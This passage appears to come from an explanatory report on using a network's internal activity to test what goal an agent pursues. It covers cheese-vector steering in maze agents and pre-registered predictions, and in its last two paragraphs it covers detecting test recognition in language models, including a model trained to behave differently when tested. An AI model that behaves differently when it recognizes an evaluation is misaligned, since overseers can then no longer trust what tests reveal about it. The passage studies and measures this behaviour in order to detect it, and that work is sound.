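Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. This suggests that the network uses information about the cheese, which counts against the hypothesis that it only seeks the corner. But the two failed predictions show that the dial is too simple a model, which a researcher who tried only the successful changes would not have discovered.

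Mini and colleagues also measured how well they could steer the mouse to a chosen square after removing the cheese. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at each step of the direct route. In mazes of 13 by 13 cells, it averaged 0.647 when they changed a single channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels that track the cheese's location. At these rates, a mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong turn about 1.3% of the time with one channel changed and about twice as often, 2.6%, with all 11 changed.

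Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either change, so the network must have other ways of following the cheese that the researchers had not found. This limits what a tester can conclude from not finding a proxy inside a network, because part of the mechanism may be somewhere nobody has looked.

The maze experiments suggest an exception to the HackAtari researchers' view that only altering the environment can explicitly expose a shortcut. Mini and colleagues changed the network's internal values and measured the effect on its choices. This is stronger evidence than a map of the pixels the network responds to, because a network can contain a signal that does not control its actions, such as the CoinRun critic's preference for the end wall.

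Internal evidence is most useful when the remaining goals predict different results. To separate coin-seeking from yellow-seeking, a tester could find the channels that track a yellow coin's position and check whether they also track a yellow gem's. If they do, transplanting their activity from a level with a gem should make the agent move toward the gem's position. This test also requires showing the network something that was not in training, so the tester still has to think of the right alternative.

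Testers should write down their predictions in advance, because a network has thousands of internal values, and someone who tries enough changes will find one that seems to support almost any explanation. Mini and colleagues, for example, chose the size of one change by trying different values on a single maze. A tester who does this should then fix the size and predict the agent's turns in new mazes. If the agent would otherwise turn the predicted way half the time, the probability of getting at least 18 of 20 predictions right by luck is about 0.0002.

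Researchers have begun to use similar methods on test recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a language model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they had trained the difference into the model, they knew what the correct result should be. If a model had learned to recognize tests on its own, the tester would not know whether the adjustment had removed the recognition completely or had also changed something else.

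Developers also look inside their own models for signs that the model recognizes a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic has an investigator examine internal readouts from its behavioral audits, and a judge scores how clearly they link this recognition to a choice the model made. The link was clear enough to count in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, Anthropic could suppress the recognition in those transcripts, let the model choose again, and compare the two choices.
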